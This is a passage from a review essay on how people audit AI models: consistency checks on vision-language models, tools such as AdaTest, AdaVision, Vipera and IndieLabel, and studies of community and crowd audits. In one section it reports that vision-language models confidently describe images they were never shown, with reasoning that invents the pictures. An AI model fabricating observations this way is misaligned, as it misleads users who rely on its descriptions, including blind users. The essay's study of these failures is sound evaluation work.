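Five participants used a more reliable test. They looked for neighbouring frames that were almost identical and compared the model's answers. If the model reports a lamp post in one frame but not in the next, and the lamp post hasn't moved, the auditor knows without any labels that at least one answer is wrong. A model that answered by coin flip would match on all five objects in two such frames only once in 32 tries. But matching answers are weak evidence that a model is right, since it can easily make the same mistake twice.

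Some participants also used what they knew about the world. Experts paired "white cane" with "person with a disability" and rated a model highly if it reported both in the same frame. Three people recommended checking objects that appear and disappear during a clip, because a model has to follow the video to get such a row right. Others considered the consequences of an error. One participant said he could accept a few mistakes in a tool for describing videos, but would penalise a navigation aid for missing a car or a crosswalk.

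### How much the figures prove

The R² of 0.90 comes from only three models. If the line was fitted to one median rating per model, three unrelated points would produce an R² at least that high about one time in five. Among GPV-1, BLIP and GPT-4V, only GPV-1 and GPT-4V received significantly different ratings. The ratings clearly separate random answers from true ones, and a weak model from a much stronger one, but they have not been shown to separate two models of similar quality.

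The R² of 0.83 has other weaknesses. Islam and colleagues plotted the median rating for each range of F1 scores. They included the true labels, which always score 1.0 and so anchor the top end of the line. If they calculated R² from these medians, as the graph suggests, it leaves out most of the disagreement between individual ratings and is a poor guide to how far to trust one auditor's rating of one clip.

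Islam and colleagues also conclude that experience in machine learning makes no significant difference to how well people use the tool. Experts and novices did not differ significantly in the quality of their ratings (p = 0.495) or in the time they took (p = 0.071). But with only seven experts and eight novices, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. To show that the two groups perform equally well, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the real difference is smaller.

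The published test results are also hard to reconcile with the number of ratings. The experts gave 175 ratings and the novices 200. With groups that size, the Mann-Whitney U of 15,118.5 reported for rating quality would give a p-value of about 0.02, not the reported 0.495. Either the test covered fewer ratings or one of the figures is wrong.

A larger gap in the evidence is that participants used no other tool for comparison, such as a plain table showing the same frames with the model's answers. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the grid helped and how much people would have worked out anyway by checking a few answers. It also isn't clear whether the grid reduced effort. Participants averaged 47.55 out of 100 on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The researchers consider this low, but a plain table might have scored lower.

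Twelve of the 15 participants were graduate students, whom the researchers recruited mainly through university and personal contacts. They may be more comfortable with a dense grid than the people Islam and colleagues designed it for, the companions of blind people. Newer models have also replaced GPV-1, BLIP and GPT-4V, which date from 2021 to 2023. If newer models make fewer errors, auditors will see fewer checkerboards, and the errors that remain may be in rows that look orderly.

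### A tidy grid from the worse model

A constructed example shows how this could mislead an auditor. A clip has ten frames, with a car and a person in all of them and a crosswalk in frames 4 to 6. The auditor adds snow as a spy object. Two models give these answers:

| Object | Frames where it is present | Model A reports it in | Model B reports it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1–10 | 1–10 | all except 3 |
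| Person | 1–10 | 1–10 | all except 8 |
| Crosswalk | 4–6 | none | 4–6 |
| Snow (spy) | none | none | none |

Model A has 20 correct detections, no false detections and three misses, so its F1 score is 40/43, or 0.93. Model B has 21 correct detections, no false detections and two misses, for an F1 score of 42/44, or 0.95.

Model A's grid consists of four uniform rows, two green and two red. An auditor who checks the first two cells of each row, as auditors usually do, will find eight correct answers, because there is no crosswalk in frames 1 and 2. In Model B's grid, the cells at frames 3 and 8 stand out. The auditor checks both, and both are wrong. The isolated group of three green crosswalk cells is correct, which may restore some confidence. Even so, the auditor has found two errors in Model B and none in Model A, and could easily prefer Model A, even though it would never warn a blind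 pedestrian about a crosswalk.

The better model's F1 score is only slightly higher because the scores pool all the cells, and the crosswalk accounts for just three of the 23 detections a perfect model would make. Averaging separate F1 scores for the car, the person and the crosswalk gives 0.67 for Model A and 0.96 for Model B. Islam and colleagues used pooled scores, so a rating could match them closely and still not reflect a model's complete failure on a rare object.

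This example shows which checks would help, but not how often auditors would make the mistake, and the study did not test a pair of models like this. The spy object doesn't help here because both models pass. Choosing cells at random is better than starting at the left of each row. Eight random cells from Model A's grid would include at least one of its three errors about half the time, and five random cells from the crosswalk row alone would do so 92% of the time.

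The most reliable method is to look at the video before the grid. An auditor who has noted that the crosswalk appears in frames 4 to 6 knows that its row must change colour twice, so an entirely red row is wrong. In a live audit, the auditor could then show Model A a clear close-up of a crosswalk, or ask about a "zebra crossing" instead. If the model recognised the close-up, the crosswalks in the clip may have been too small or too far away. If it responded only to the other name, the problem was the wording.

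### Blank frames and frames from another street

Model A reports a car and a person in every frame but never a crosswalk or snow, so it could have produced the whole grid without using the video.

Vision-language models do sometimes answer this way. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images in 20 categories but left the images out. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details they could not have seen, and did so more than 60% of the time on average. When prompts included extra instructions of the kind evaluators often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

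The answers were also often correct. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. The wording and general knowledge were enough to answer many of the questions. The models' written reasoning did not help identify these cases, because it described imaginary pictures in the same way as real ones.

One of IKIWISI's participants found a simple check for this. His clip included a blank frame between two scenes, and he treated it as a "spy" column, since any green cell in it had to be a false detection. Asadi and colleagues suggest a broader version, in which an evaluator compares a model's answers with and without the image. An auditor could produce the grid a second time with every frame removed. If the rows for "car" and "person" stayed green, the green cells in the first grid would be poor evidence that the model had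 recognised anything.

Developers can train a model to pass the blank-frame test, but it may still answer questions about the wrong image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a way to train a model to decline when the image is blank or doesn't match the question. The trained model no longer answered questions about blank images. Most of its remaining errors occurred when a real image of the right kind replaced the one the question was about. It also declined some questions about valid images. An auditor should therefore also insert a frame from a different street. If that street has no cars, a model that uses the picture should turn the cell for "car" red.

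### When the auditor cannot see the picture

All of these checks require someone who can see the frames, but blind people often have to judge a description on their own. Many already run a picture through several apps and look for differences. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested a tool that does this for them.

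Fifteen blind and low-vision people each examined descriptions of nine difficult images, such as blurry photographs and complicated charts. For three of the images, they received a single description. For another three, they received a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the last three, they received a summary of nine such descriptions showing where the models agreed and disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that were wrong, impossible to verify from the image or opinions. The researchers then checked the claims against the images.

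| | One description | List of nine | Summaries of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or unverifiable claims flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Unlike the IKIWISI study, this one had a comparison, and people who saw several descriptions found many more faults. The comparison isn't quite even, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one and probably more errors to find. This may also partly explain the lower reliability ratings.

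When people saw several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on inconsistencies between them, which accounted for 112 of the 118 flags made with the summaries. This sometimes misled them. One participant flagged the mention of Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it, but the map did show Romania. When people saw a single description, they were more likely to flag missing details or hesitant wording. One participant trusted a chart description because it sounded factual, though it was among the least accurate in the study.

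Comparing models' descriptions can't reveal an error that all the models make. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study said she felt "pretty secure" about the points on which every model agreed. But agreement among models may be weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. In tests by Liu and colleagues, image classifiers shared many more mistakes with each other than with people.

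## How do auditors find failures they did not think to look for?

IKIWISI's auditors picked objects from a fixed list and checked them in a clip they already had. A translation system accepts any sentence, so its auditors have no such list and cannot try every input. If the system is good, very few sentences will make it fail. Auditors therefore start from hunches, and they can miss faults that nobody suspected.

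An auditor's hunches can be narrow. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) asked a bilingual speaker with no technical background to find English sentences that a commercial system translated into Portuguese with the wrong gender. Working alone, the speaker combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and professions ("My mom is a doctor"), and found four errors. With suggestions from a language model, the same person found 32 errors, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates. One of the new sentences was "The woman with the red dress is my best friend".

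A checklist can help auditors search more widely. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which combines a grid of general language abilities and test types with a tool that helps people generate many test sentences. In the paper's user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. But a person still has to think of each kind of sentence. AdaTest, Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool, uses a language model to come up with most of them.

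### How AdaTest searches

A test in AdaTest pairs an input with an expectation about the model's output, for example that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. AdaTest gives each test a failure score, such as the probability that the target model assigns to the wrong answer. The auditor organizes the tests into a tree of topics and subtopics, like folders on a computer.

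In each round, AdaTest selects about seven tests from the current topic, favouring those with high failure scores, and gives them to GPT-3 as the start of a list. GPT-3 then generates possible next items, typically 25 to 150. AdaTest runs these through the target model and puts the most likely failures at the top. The auditor reads the top few, accepts those that are valid and on topic, and may sort them into subtopics. The next round starts from the enlarged collection of tests.

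It makes sense for GPT-3 to suggest tests and for people to judge them, because people write tests slowly but can quickly tell whether a test is sensible. GPT-3 writes many tests quickly, and some can be nonsense as long as a reasonable share of the top suggestions are valid.

Auditors can start the search with tests that the model passes. In one session, an auditor testing a sentiment classifier accepted four suggested sentences. The classifier had 0 confidence that the first, "This is not good", was positive. That confidence rose to 0.28 and then 0.60 for mild complaints about a pizza and a plate of Thai escargot, and reached 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". Each accepted sentence moved the next suggestions closer to a failure. Ribeiro and Lundberg call this hill climbing.

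### From one odd output to a group of failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg also describe a longer search for failures in Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative. They began with a topic called "Sensitive", using tests from CheckList. The first round of suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which the classifier labelled negative. The CheckList tests had not exposed this type of failure in commercial models. The error could have been specific to that one sentence.

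The auditor then sorted the suggestions, rejecting "I am tired of being silenced" because negative is a fair label for it, and put the valid tests into two new subtopics, "Racial" and "Immigration". The immigration sentences were only borderline failures, so the auditor opened that subtopic and requested more like them. The next round produced clearer failures, such as "I am an undocumented new hire". After a few more rounds, the tree also had subtopics for disability ("I am hard of hearing"), survivors ("I am a cancer survivor") and homelessness ("I opened a homeless shelter once"). The single odd output had led to a named group of failures, in which the classifier calls neutral or positive statements negative because they mention a disadvantaged group or a hardship.

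Ribeiro and Lundberg then ran the same tree on two other companies' classifiers. Google's classifier failed in most topics immediately. It passed the existing immigration tests, but one more round of suggestions found inputs it failed on, such as "I am an immigrant myself". Amazon's classifier passed even the enlarged immigration set but failed on new suggestions such as "I am a DREAMer", a term for people brought to the United States as children without legal status. A tree built on one model is a good place to start auditing another, but passing its tests is weak evidence that the second model doesn't have the same fault.

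### How much more auditors found

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with experience in machine learning and language processing. The participants tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2's next-word suggestions. They had eight minutes per topic and started with four tests that the model passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. This count excluded invalid tests and near-duplicates, but several sentences could still expose the same fault, so the participants may not have found five times as many kinds of failure.

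A second study recruited 24 people with no background in programming or machine learning, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, rated as toxic. The participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every sentence themselves. But they always wrote their own sentences first, for five minutes, before using AdaTest for ten, so they had time to learn which kinds of statements the model misrated. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that this learning could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as productive.

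Suggestions from a language model did not make up for participants' unfamiliarity with the people affected. Participants wrote some statements from their own political viewpoint and others while playing someone from the opposite side. Other raters judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements that represented their side, and they accepted the role-played statements half as often as those written from the writer's own viewpoint.

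AdaTest also helped developers find faults in a model they had already tested thoroughly. A team at a large software company was building a classifier to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes. They had looked for bugs with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write training examples to fix them. In an hour with AdaTest, two team members found many new bugs, along with some they thought they had fixed. For instance, the classifier still treated "John will wait for the decision" as a task.

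### Requests and hypotheses in AdaTest++

In AdaTest, the auditor steers GPT-3 mainly by choosing which tests to keep, and can't easily tell what GPT-3 will treat as similar. Rastogi and colleagues built AdaTest++ to give auditors more control. Auditors can type a request, such as "Write sentences about friendship". A diagram of the topic tree stays on screen and shows how many tests pass and fail in each topic.

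To help less experienced auditors write good requests, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers who had each studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. These experts sometimes started from known weaknesses of language models, such as negation or stereotypes, and sometimes from a surprising output that they tried to explain. One saw a sentiment classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive and guessed that the model would make the same mistake whenever good news came before bad news. Another expert reached a similar idea from "They give their best effort, but they are always late".

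The second expert wanted to test the idea with sentences that all began "The employee gives their best effort but" and ended with mild criticism. Rastogi and colleagues turned this approach into a template in which the auditor fixes part of a sentence and the language model fills in the rest. With another of their five templates, the auditor asks the model to list the kinds of test a subject allows, which can suggest topics the auditor hadn't considered.

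To test whether the order of the halves is what matters, the auditor needs sentences that break the pattern as well as ones that fit it. The auditor should reverse the halves, as in "They are always late, but they give their best effort", and try sentences with two negative halves. If the classifier still called these sentences positive, the original explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

Six practitioners at a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. They found about 0.8 failures per minute on average and created 27 topics, only two of which overlapped. More auditors would probably have found more failures. AdaTest++'s language model wrote 80% of the failing tests in the sentiment audit and just over 60% in the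 other.

The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the new features helped. The rate was within the 0.6 to 2 failures per minute found in the AdaTest studies, where participants had an easier job because they started with a specific topic and some tests.

The recordings show more about how unplanned discoveries happen. Auditors of the bot first wrote questions from their own experience, and one thought to test arithmetic after seeing a child's maths book nearby. Later, they noticed surprises among suggestions they had requested for another purpose. One saw the bot repeat a question instead of answering it, made a new topic for this fault, and found more examples while looking for something else.

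Auditors were worse at looking for evidence against their own ideas. Two who suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic did not save the questions it answered correctly. Another wanted to know whether the sentiment classifier was biased against Mormons, but asked only for sentences that showed bias against them. Without ordinary sentences about Mormons, the auditor couldn't tell whether the classifier was reacting to the group's name or to the hostile wording.

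### Searching for difficult photographs

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, applied the same approach to images. Their tool, AdaVision, uses CLIP to search LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, for ones that match the auditor's description.

An auditor might start by typing "stop sign". AdaVision retrieves matching pictures and runs the target model on them, and the auditor marks a few as passed, failed or off-topic. For the next search, AdaVision combines the description with up to three of the marked pictures. It chooses these at random, with weights that favour confident failures:

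weight = 1 − y·s

Here y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and s is the target model's confidence, from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a failure has a weight of 1.9 and a pass has a weight of 0.1, so the failure is 19 times as likely to shape the next search. Small classifiers trained on the auditor's marks then sort the new pictures, putting likely failures first and likely off-topic pictures last.

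AdaVision also suggests new topics. It prompts GPT-3 with requests such as "List some unusual varieties of stop sign", together with topics that have already produced many failures. The auditor chooses which of the suggestions to explore.

In a study of AdaVision, 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field tested vision models. Sixteen tested an image classifier, ViT-H/14, on bananas and brooms. Another 16 tested Google's object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model, OFA-Huge, on scenes from kitchens and primary schools. Each person did one round of 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and another with a simpler version that searched only by description. The order was random, and each person tested a different category in each round.

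| | AdaVision | Search by description only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who found at least one failure-prone topic | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Participants who found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty rating (out of 5) | 3.05 | 4.10 |

A topic counted as failure-prone once it contained eight failures for the object detector or ten for the other models. Participants were told to move on at that point so they couldn't inflate their totals by staying in one productive topic. Even so, they found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. For example, they found that ViT-H/14 often reported a microwave when a picture showed only a kitchen countertop, and that Google's detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

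The simpler version lacked the adaptive search, the automatic sorting and the topic suggestions, so the user study can't separate their effects. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues tested the adaptive search alone on 12 broad descriptions, such as "a photo of a lemon". With 100 pictures retrieved per description, it found more failures than searching by description, mainly because once it had found a few failures, it quickly found similar ones.

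The auditor's judgement also mattered. Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino, a program that groups a model's known errors and writes a description of each group. Depending on how Domino wrote its descriptions, 33% or 62% of them were meaningless or didn't mention the right object. One read "a photo of skiing at sandal". ViT-H/14 failed on 7% to 9% of the new pictures retrieved for the descriptions that made sense, and on 28% of those retrieved for AdaVision's topics.

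AdaVision can find only images that are in its collection and that CLIP can match to a description. Its collection, LAION-5B, covers everyday scenes well but may be unsuitable for medical or satellite images. CLIP also does worse with complicated descriptions, especially ones that depend on who is doing what to whom.

### Patterns across generated images

An image generator can have faults that are visible only across many pictures, such as a bias that makes it draw every doctor as a man. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding such patterns.

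In Vipera, the auditor enters a prompt, such as "A cinematic photo of a doctor", and chooses how many images to generate. The tool selects four of them at random, and Gemini 2.5 Flash identifies the main objects in each. Vipera merges the results into a scene graph, a tree that might list a doctor and a nurse in the foreground and medical equipment in the background. The auditor can then attach a criterion to any object, such as "gender" to "doctor". GPT-5-mini labels the images by that criterion, and a bar chart shows how many fall into each category.

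Vipera makes two kinds of suggestion. It can point out a difference between two images and propose it as a criterion, for example whether the doctor has a stethoscope. It can also propose a related prompt, such as one with "nurse" in place of "doctor", and apply the existing criteria to the new images so the auditor can compare the charts. The auditor decides whether to use either suggestion.

Vipera's initial scene graph is likely to omit rare objects. If an object appears in one of 20 images, Vipera has only a 20% chance of including that image in its sample of four. Even if it does, the graph may leave the object out because it keeps at most five of the items at the ends of its branches. Auditors can add missing objects themselves, but only if they notice them.

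Twenty students and four expert auditors used versions of Vipera to test Stable Diffusion XL. Each person used three of the four versions, for 15 minutes each. All four versions could label images and draw charts.

| System | Scene graph | Suggestions | Participants | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 24 | First |
| B | Yes | No | 12 | Second |
| C | No | Yes | 12 | Second |
| D (full Vipera) | Yes | Yes | 24 | Third |

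Participants tried more criteria with B, C and D than with A, and the most with D. Only the systems with suggestions clearly increased the number of prompts and images. Suggestions also made C less mentally demanding than A, and participants rated their own performance higher with D than with A. No other differences in the workload questionnaire remained significant after Huang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

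The scene graph had a less consistent effect. One participant said it made him realise he could break an image into separate elements, but others found it overwhelming or felt pressured to follow its structure. On average, participants rated the graph's usefulness at 3.50 and the suggestions' at 3.67. Huang and colleagues conclude that people found both helpful, but they also describe the scale as having seven points, which would put both ratings below the midpoint.

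More exploration did not clearly lead to more findings. As a rough count of insights, Huang and colleagues used the number of images and charts that participants bookmarked as evidence. Participants averaged 1.2 bookmarks per prompt with A and B, 0.9 with C and 0.8 with D. They may have spent more time exploring and less time recording what they found. They may also have run out of easy discoveries before reaching D, since they stayed on the same topic. The fixed order makes it impossible to separate these explanations. Huang and colleagues chose it because they expected that people who saw the full system first would judge the simpler ones by what was missing.

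Some findings may also have been wrong. Many participants noticed mistakes in the automatic labels, but only about half tried to correct them, and many relied on incorrect results. These mistakes change the bar chart, so an auditor could report a bias in the generator that was really an error by GPT-5-mini.

### Digging deeper or looking elsewhere

After finding a failure, an auditor has to decide whether to look for more like it or try something else. Suppose the auditor has an hour left and a topic that yields two failures a minute. Staying on that topic would produce 120 more examples of what may be the same fault. If the auditor instead spent ten minutes on each of six new topics, and one in three contained a fault, they would find two new kinds of failure but probably far fewer failures in total.

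Auditors need to investigate an odd output further, because one example doesn't show what causes a failure or how far it extends. They learn less from each additional example of the same failure, but the count of failures still rises steadily, which can make the audit seem more productive than it is.

To avoid getting stuck, AdaTest adds random variation to the failure scores, skips each candidate test a quarter of the time, and avoids giving GPT-3 several tests that are too similar. It also holds back tests from subtopics the auditor has already explored. But these methods mostly vary the search within the current topic, and the auditor still has to decide when to change topics.

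Auditors differ widely in how long they stay with one topic or prompt before moving on. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, one auditor explored religion in enough detail to have a subtopic for female Catholic priests in the topic tree, while others moved quickly between forms of identity. In the Vipera study, nine of the 24 participants used fewer than two prompts per system on average, and several of these spent most of their time applying different criteria to the same images. Other participants kept changing the prompt to see how the generator responded.

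An auditor who stops finding new failures may just be looking in the wrong places. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) tests another search tool, CoDev, on a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers had already used AdaTest to find and repair failures in six areas until new ones became hard to find. CoDev quickly revealed about five more types of failure in each area, with many examples of each.

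### Why the failure rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use

These tools are designed to find failures, so the share of tests that fail is a poor measure of how often the model fails in ordinary use. Suppose AdaTest generates 100 suggestions for each of two models, and Model A fails 10 of them while Model B fails 40. If the tool ranks every failure above every pass and the auditor reads only the top ten suggestions for each model, the observed failure rate will be 100% for both, although B failed four times as many. Even 10% and 40% would overestimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because GPT-3 based its suggestions on earlier failures.

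The auditor's choices distort the failure rate further. In the AdaTest++ study, about 52% of the tests that auditors saved for the sentiment classifier were failures, compared with 42% for the question-answering bot. This doesn't show that the bot was more reliable, because the auditors had different tasks and some didn't save tests that the bot passed. A statistician can correct for uneven sampling when the chance of selecting each input is known, but nobody knows how likely an auditor was to think of a particular sentence.

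A low failure rate on a fixed set of tests can mislead too. Microsoft's sentiment classifier failed only 4% of a CheckList test that included clearly positive sentences, and none of the tests in which a negation reversed a positive statement. Ribeiro and Lundberg's participants found many failures of both kinds in the same classifier. For example, it correctly labeled "I really liked this place" positive but labeled "I really like this place" neutral. The CheckList rates were accurate for the sentences tested, but not for other ways of saying the same thing.

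An auditor can get a fairer estimate of the failure rate for a group of failures by testing the model on new examples not used in the search. Gao and colleagues did this for 30 AdaVision topics, with 50 new pictures each. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.47% of these pictures, but on only 1.33% of pictures retrieved with a plain description such as "a photo of a lemon". The topics therefore described real weaknesses rather than a few unlucky pictures.

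The overall failure rate also depends on how often users submit pictures from those topics:

overall rate = (share of pictures in the topics × failure rate in the topics) + (share outside × failure rate outside)

Assuming the model failed on 1.33% of users' other pictures, its overall failure rate would be about 1.9% if the topics made up 2% of users' pictures and about 6.8% if they made up 20%. AdaVision can't measure that share because it searches a collection of web images rather than a record of what users submit.

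An auditor who needs the overall failure rate has to test inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. For rare failures, this is as slow as reviewing logs.

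## What do ordinary users and communities notice in an audit?

A search tool can rank a failure first, but the auditor still has to recognise it. In March 2025, researchers showed teachers in Hawai'i an AI-generated picture of an *'ohe kāpala*, a flat bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. The picture misrepresented the stamp, but teachers in one workshop had never heard of the object, so they had nothing to compare it with. In another workshop, a Native Hawaiian teacher refused to use the same set of examples and said that many teachers newly arrived from the US mainland would use them without hesitation.

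### What the teachers recognised

In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on O'ahu. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and about 40% of the teachers had used AI for that part of their work.

Some of the faults they reported were factual errors that only someone who knew the material would catch. One teacher asked ChatGPT to organise the *mo'olelo*, or traditional stories, that her class would read during the year. ChatGPT mixed up the story of how Maui found the islands with the one in which he catches the sun. Others noticed Hawaiian phrases that nobody would write in a letter.

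Another example was a maths puzzle for fifth graders in Honolulu, about three friends picking pineapples. Most of the teachers found it offensive because pineapple plantations contributed to the colonisation of Hawai'i, and some suggested using taro instead, a crop their pupils know from daily life. An answer key would not reveal that problem, but it would show that the answer is not a whole number. Malia picks four more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28, so Kai must have picked 4.8 pineapples.

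The teachers thought pictures of "a modern classroom in Hawai'i" looked like the 1980s, and all the children seemed to be Polynesian. One teacher estimated that about 30% of the pupils at her own school were white. Another said that someone in Kansas who had never been to Hawai'i might accept the picture. Teachers in one workshop also tried their own test by asking for a picture of *hukilau*, a traditional way of fishing. The first result was a historical line drawing, and they had to reword the prompt to get a picture of people fishing in the present day.

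The workshops can't show how often such faults occur, because the researchers chose most of the examples in advance, with advice from educators in Hawai'i, and opened each session with a talk that covered AI bias. No group of specialists judged the same outputs, so the study also doesn't show that specialists would have missed the faults. Twitter's image cropping is better evidence that specialists can miss faults that users notice. Users exposed a bias in it in 2020. Lam, Pan and colleagues report in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that the company had apparently tested the cropping model for racial and gender bias before release and found none.

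### What a crowd of strangers let pass

It is easier to pay a large crowd than to find people with the right background. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, asked 500 US adults to judge biases in AI agents, programs that make decisions on someone's behalf. To find the biases, the researchers had GPT-5.4 play 20 invented people from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political views. Every character in a test faced the same everyday choice between two actions. The researchers measured the gap between the groups that chose an action most and least often:

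gap = highest group rate − lowest group rate

For example, 25% of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, compared with 100% in every other political group, a gap of 75 percentage points. The search found 506 choices with a statistically significant gap. Participants saw 306 of these in pairs and picked which one in each pair an AI-bias review should look at first.

When the researchers gave the same pair to several participants, people agreed 52.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance (κ of about 0.06). When the researchers pooled all 8,010 choices, however, 70 cases ranked clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 when they shuffled the choices at random.

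In their written explanations, participants gave opposite readings of 31 cases. In one, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem frightened of anyone ringing the bell, while another thought it fitted how women would behave. Of the 88 participants whose explanations the researchers analysed, eight accepted a gap because it matched a stereotype they held, and seven rejected one because it didn't. One of the seven doubted a result in which men called their children's caregivers more often than women did, because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure".

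Stereotypes that seemed believable tended to rank low. In the case ranked 276th out of 306, all 20 non-binary characters wrote their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. Cases about gender identity ranked below those about race or politics, even when every character in a group had acted the same way. Participants had to choose one case from each pair, so a low rank doesn't mean they thought the case was harmless.

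The crowd in Alexander and colleagues' study also had little room to investigate. Participants saw finished cases and could not change the scenario to test a suspicion, which the teachers did with the fishing picture. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* and similar work on industry audits distinguish designs led by practitioners from designs led by users. In that paper, the practitioner-led end of the range consists of crowd tasks that the requester tightly constrains.

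### Turning an observation into a report

A teacher who rejects a picture of a stamp helps only their own lesson unless they record what was wrong in a form that other people can check. WeAudit, a 2025 platform for auditing image generators, organises this work into two loops. In the investigation loop, an auditor explores prompts, inspects the outputs, and reflects on what seems wrong and whom it could hurt. In the deliberation loop, the auditor files a report, and other users discuss it and verify whether the problem is real. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) describes WeAudit's purpose as letting community members audit together and report harms in ways that developers can act on. HAAC, a 2026 system, adds AI agents to this workflow.

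The bamboo stamp shows why both loops matter. A developer can do little with a report that says only "This picture is wrong." During the investigation, the teacher could ask for the stamp by its Hawaiian name and then by an English description, to find out whether the model fails on the Hawaiian word or cannot draw the object. The report could include both prompts, both pictures, and a description of a real stamp. Another person who knows the craft could confirm the description, and a developer with no knowledge of Hawai'i could rerun the prompts after a fix.

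How well a report can be verified depends on who reviews it. If the teachers who had never heard of the stamp had reviewed this one, they could have confirmed only that the prompt produced the picture. Zhao and colleagues propose a tool that would send uncertain reports to more experienced members of the community and let newcomers search earlier reports to see what others noticed. They sketched the tool from the teachers' ideas but have not tested whether it improves judgement.

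The teachers also wanted to trace an AI model's claim to its source and learn who had taught the source's author. Teachers can interpret the same Hawaiian proverb differently, so there may be no single correct reading to check the claim against. A citation alone would omit the lineage of teachers that a Hawaiian reader uses to decide whether to trust an interpretation.

### Predicting thousands of opinions from twenty ratings

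Reports about single outputs don't show how widespread a problem is. A user would have to rate thousands of comments to find out where a comment filter differs from their own judgement. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that needs only a few ratings from the user and predicts the rest. In the public version, the user rates 20 social media posts, and the tool estimates how they would rate thousands more. It then shows where these estimates differ from the scores of Perspective, the comment-moderation tool.

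The predictions come from collaborative filtering, the technique that film services use to guess what a viewer will like. It relies on ratings from many earlier annotators, kept separate instead of averaged. A simplified example, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), shows the idea:

| Post | New user | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled insult | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Joke with a swear word | 0 | 1 | 3 |
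| Friendly use of a reclaimed slur | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Post the user hasn't rated | ? | 3 | 0 |

The new user's ratings are close to A's and far from B's. If the system gives A's ratings nine times the weight of B's, it predicts 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 for the last post. If Perspective rated that post harmless, the tool would list it as a likely disagreement.

Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel to audit Perspective. Lam and colleagues report that the participants found problems already known from formal audits and others that had received little attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate that reinforce stigma and flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed.

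The predicted ratings can be wrong, and errors matter more when real disagreements are rare. Suppose a user would disagree with the filter on 500 of 10,000 posts, and the tool predicts the user's verdict correctly 90% of the time. It will list 450 of the real disagreements, along with 950 posts where the user agrees with the filter. Only about a third of the listed posts would be real disagreements, so the user has to read the posts before putting them in a report.

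*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of error in a related system that predicts individual annotators' ratings on the same 0-to-4 scale. The system's predictions were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that gave everyone the same prediction. An error of that size could easily change the verdict on a borderline comment.

A more serious problem arises when none of the earlier annotators share the user's knowledge. If the user recognises a coded insult that all of them took as harmless, the tool would predict that the user finds it harmless too. If Perspective also rated it harmless, the post would never appear on the list. Collaborative filtering is therefore weakest where a user's experience is most unusual, which is also where their audit could add the most. Users can partly compensate by searching for such posts and rating them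 directly.

### Faults that depend on a user's history

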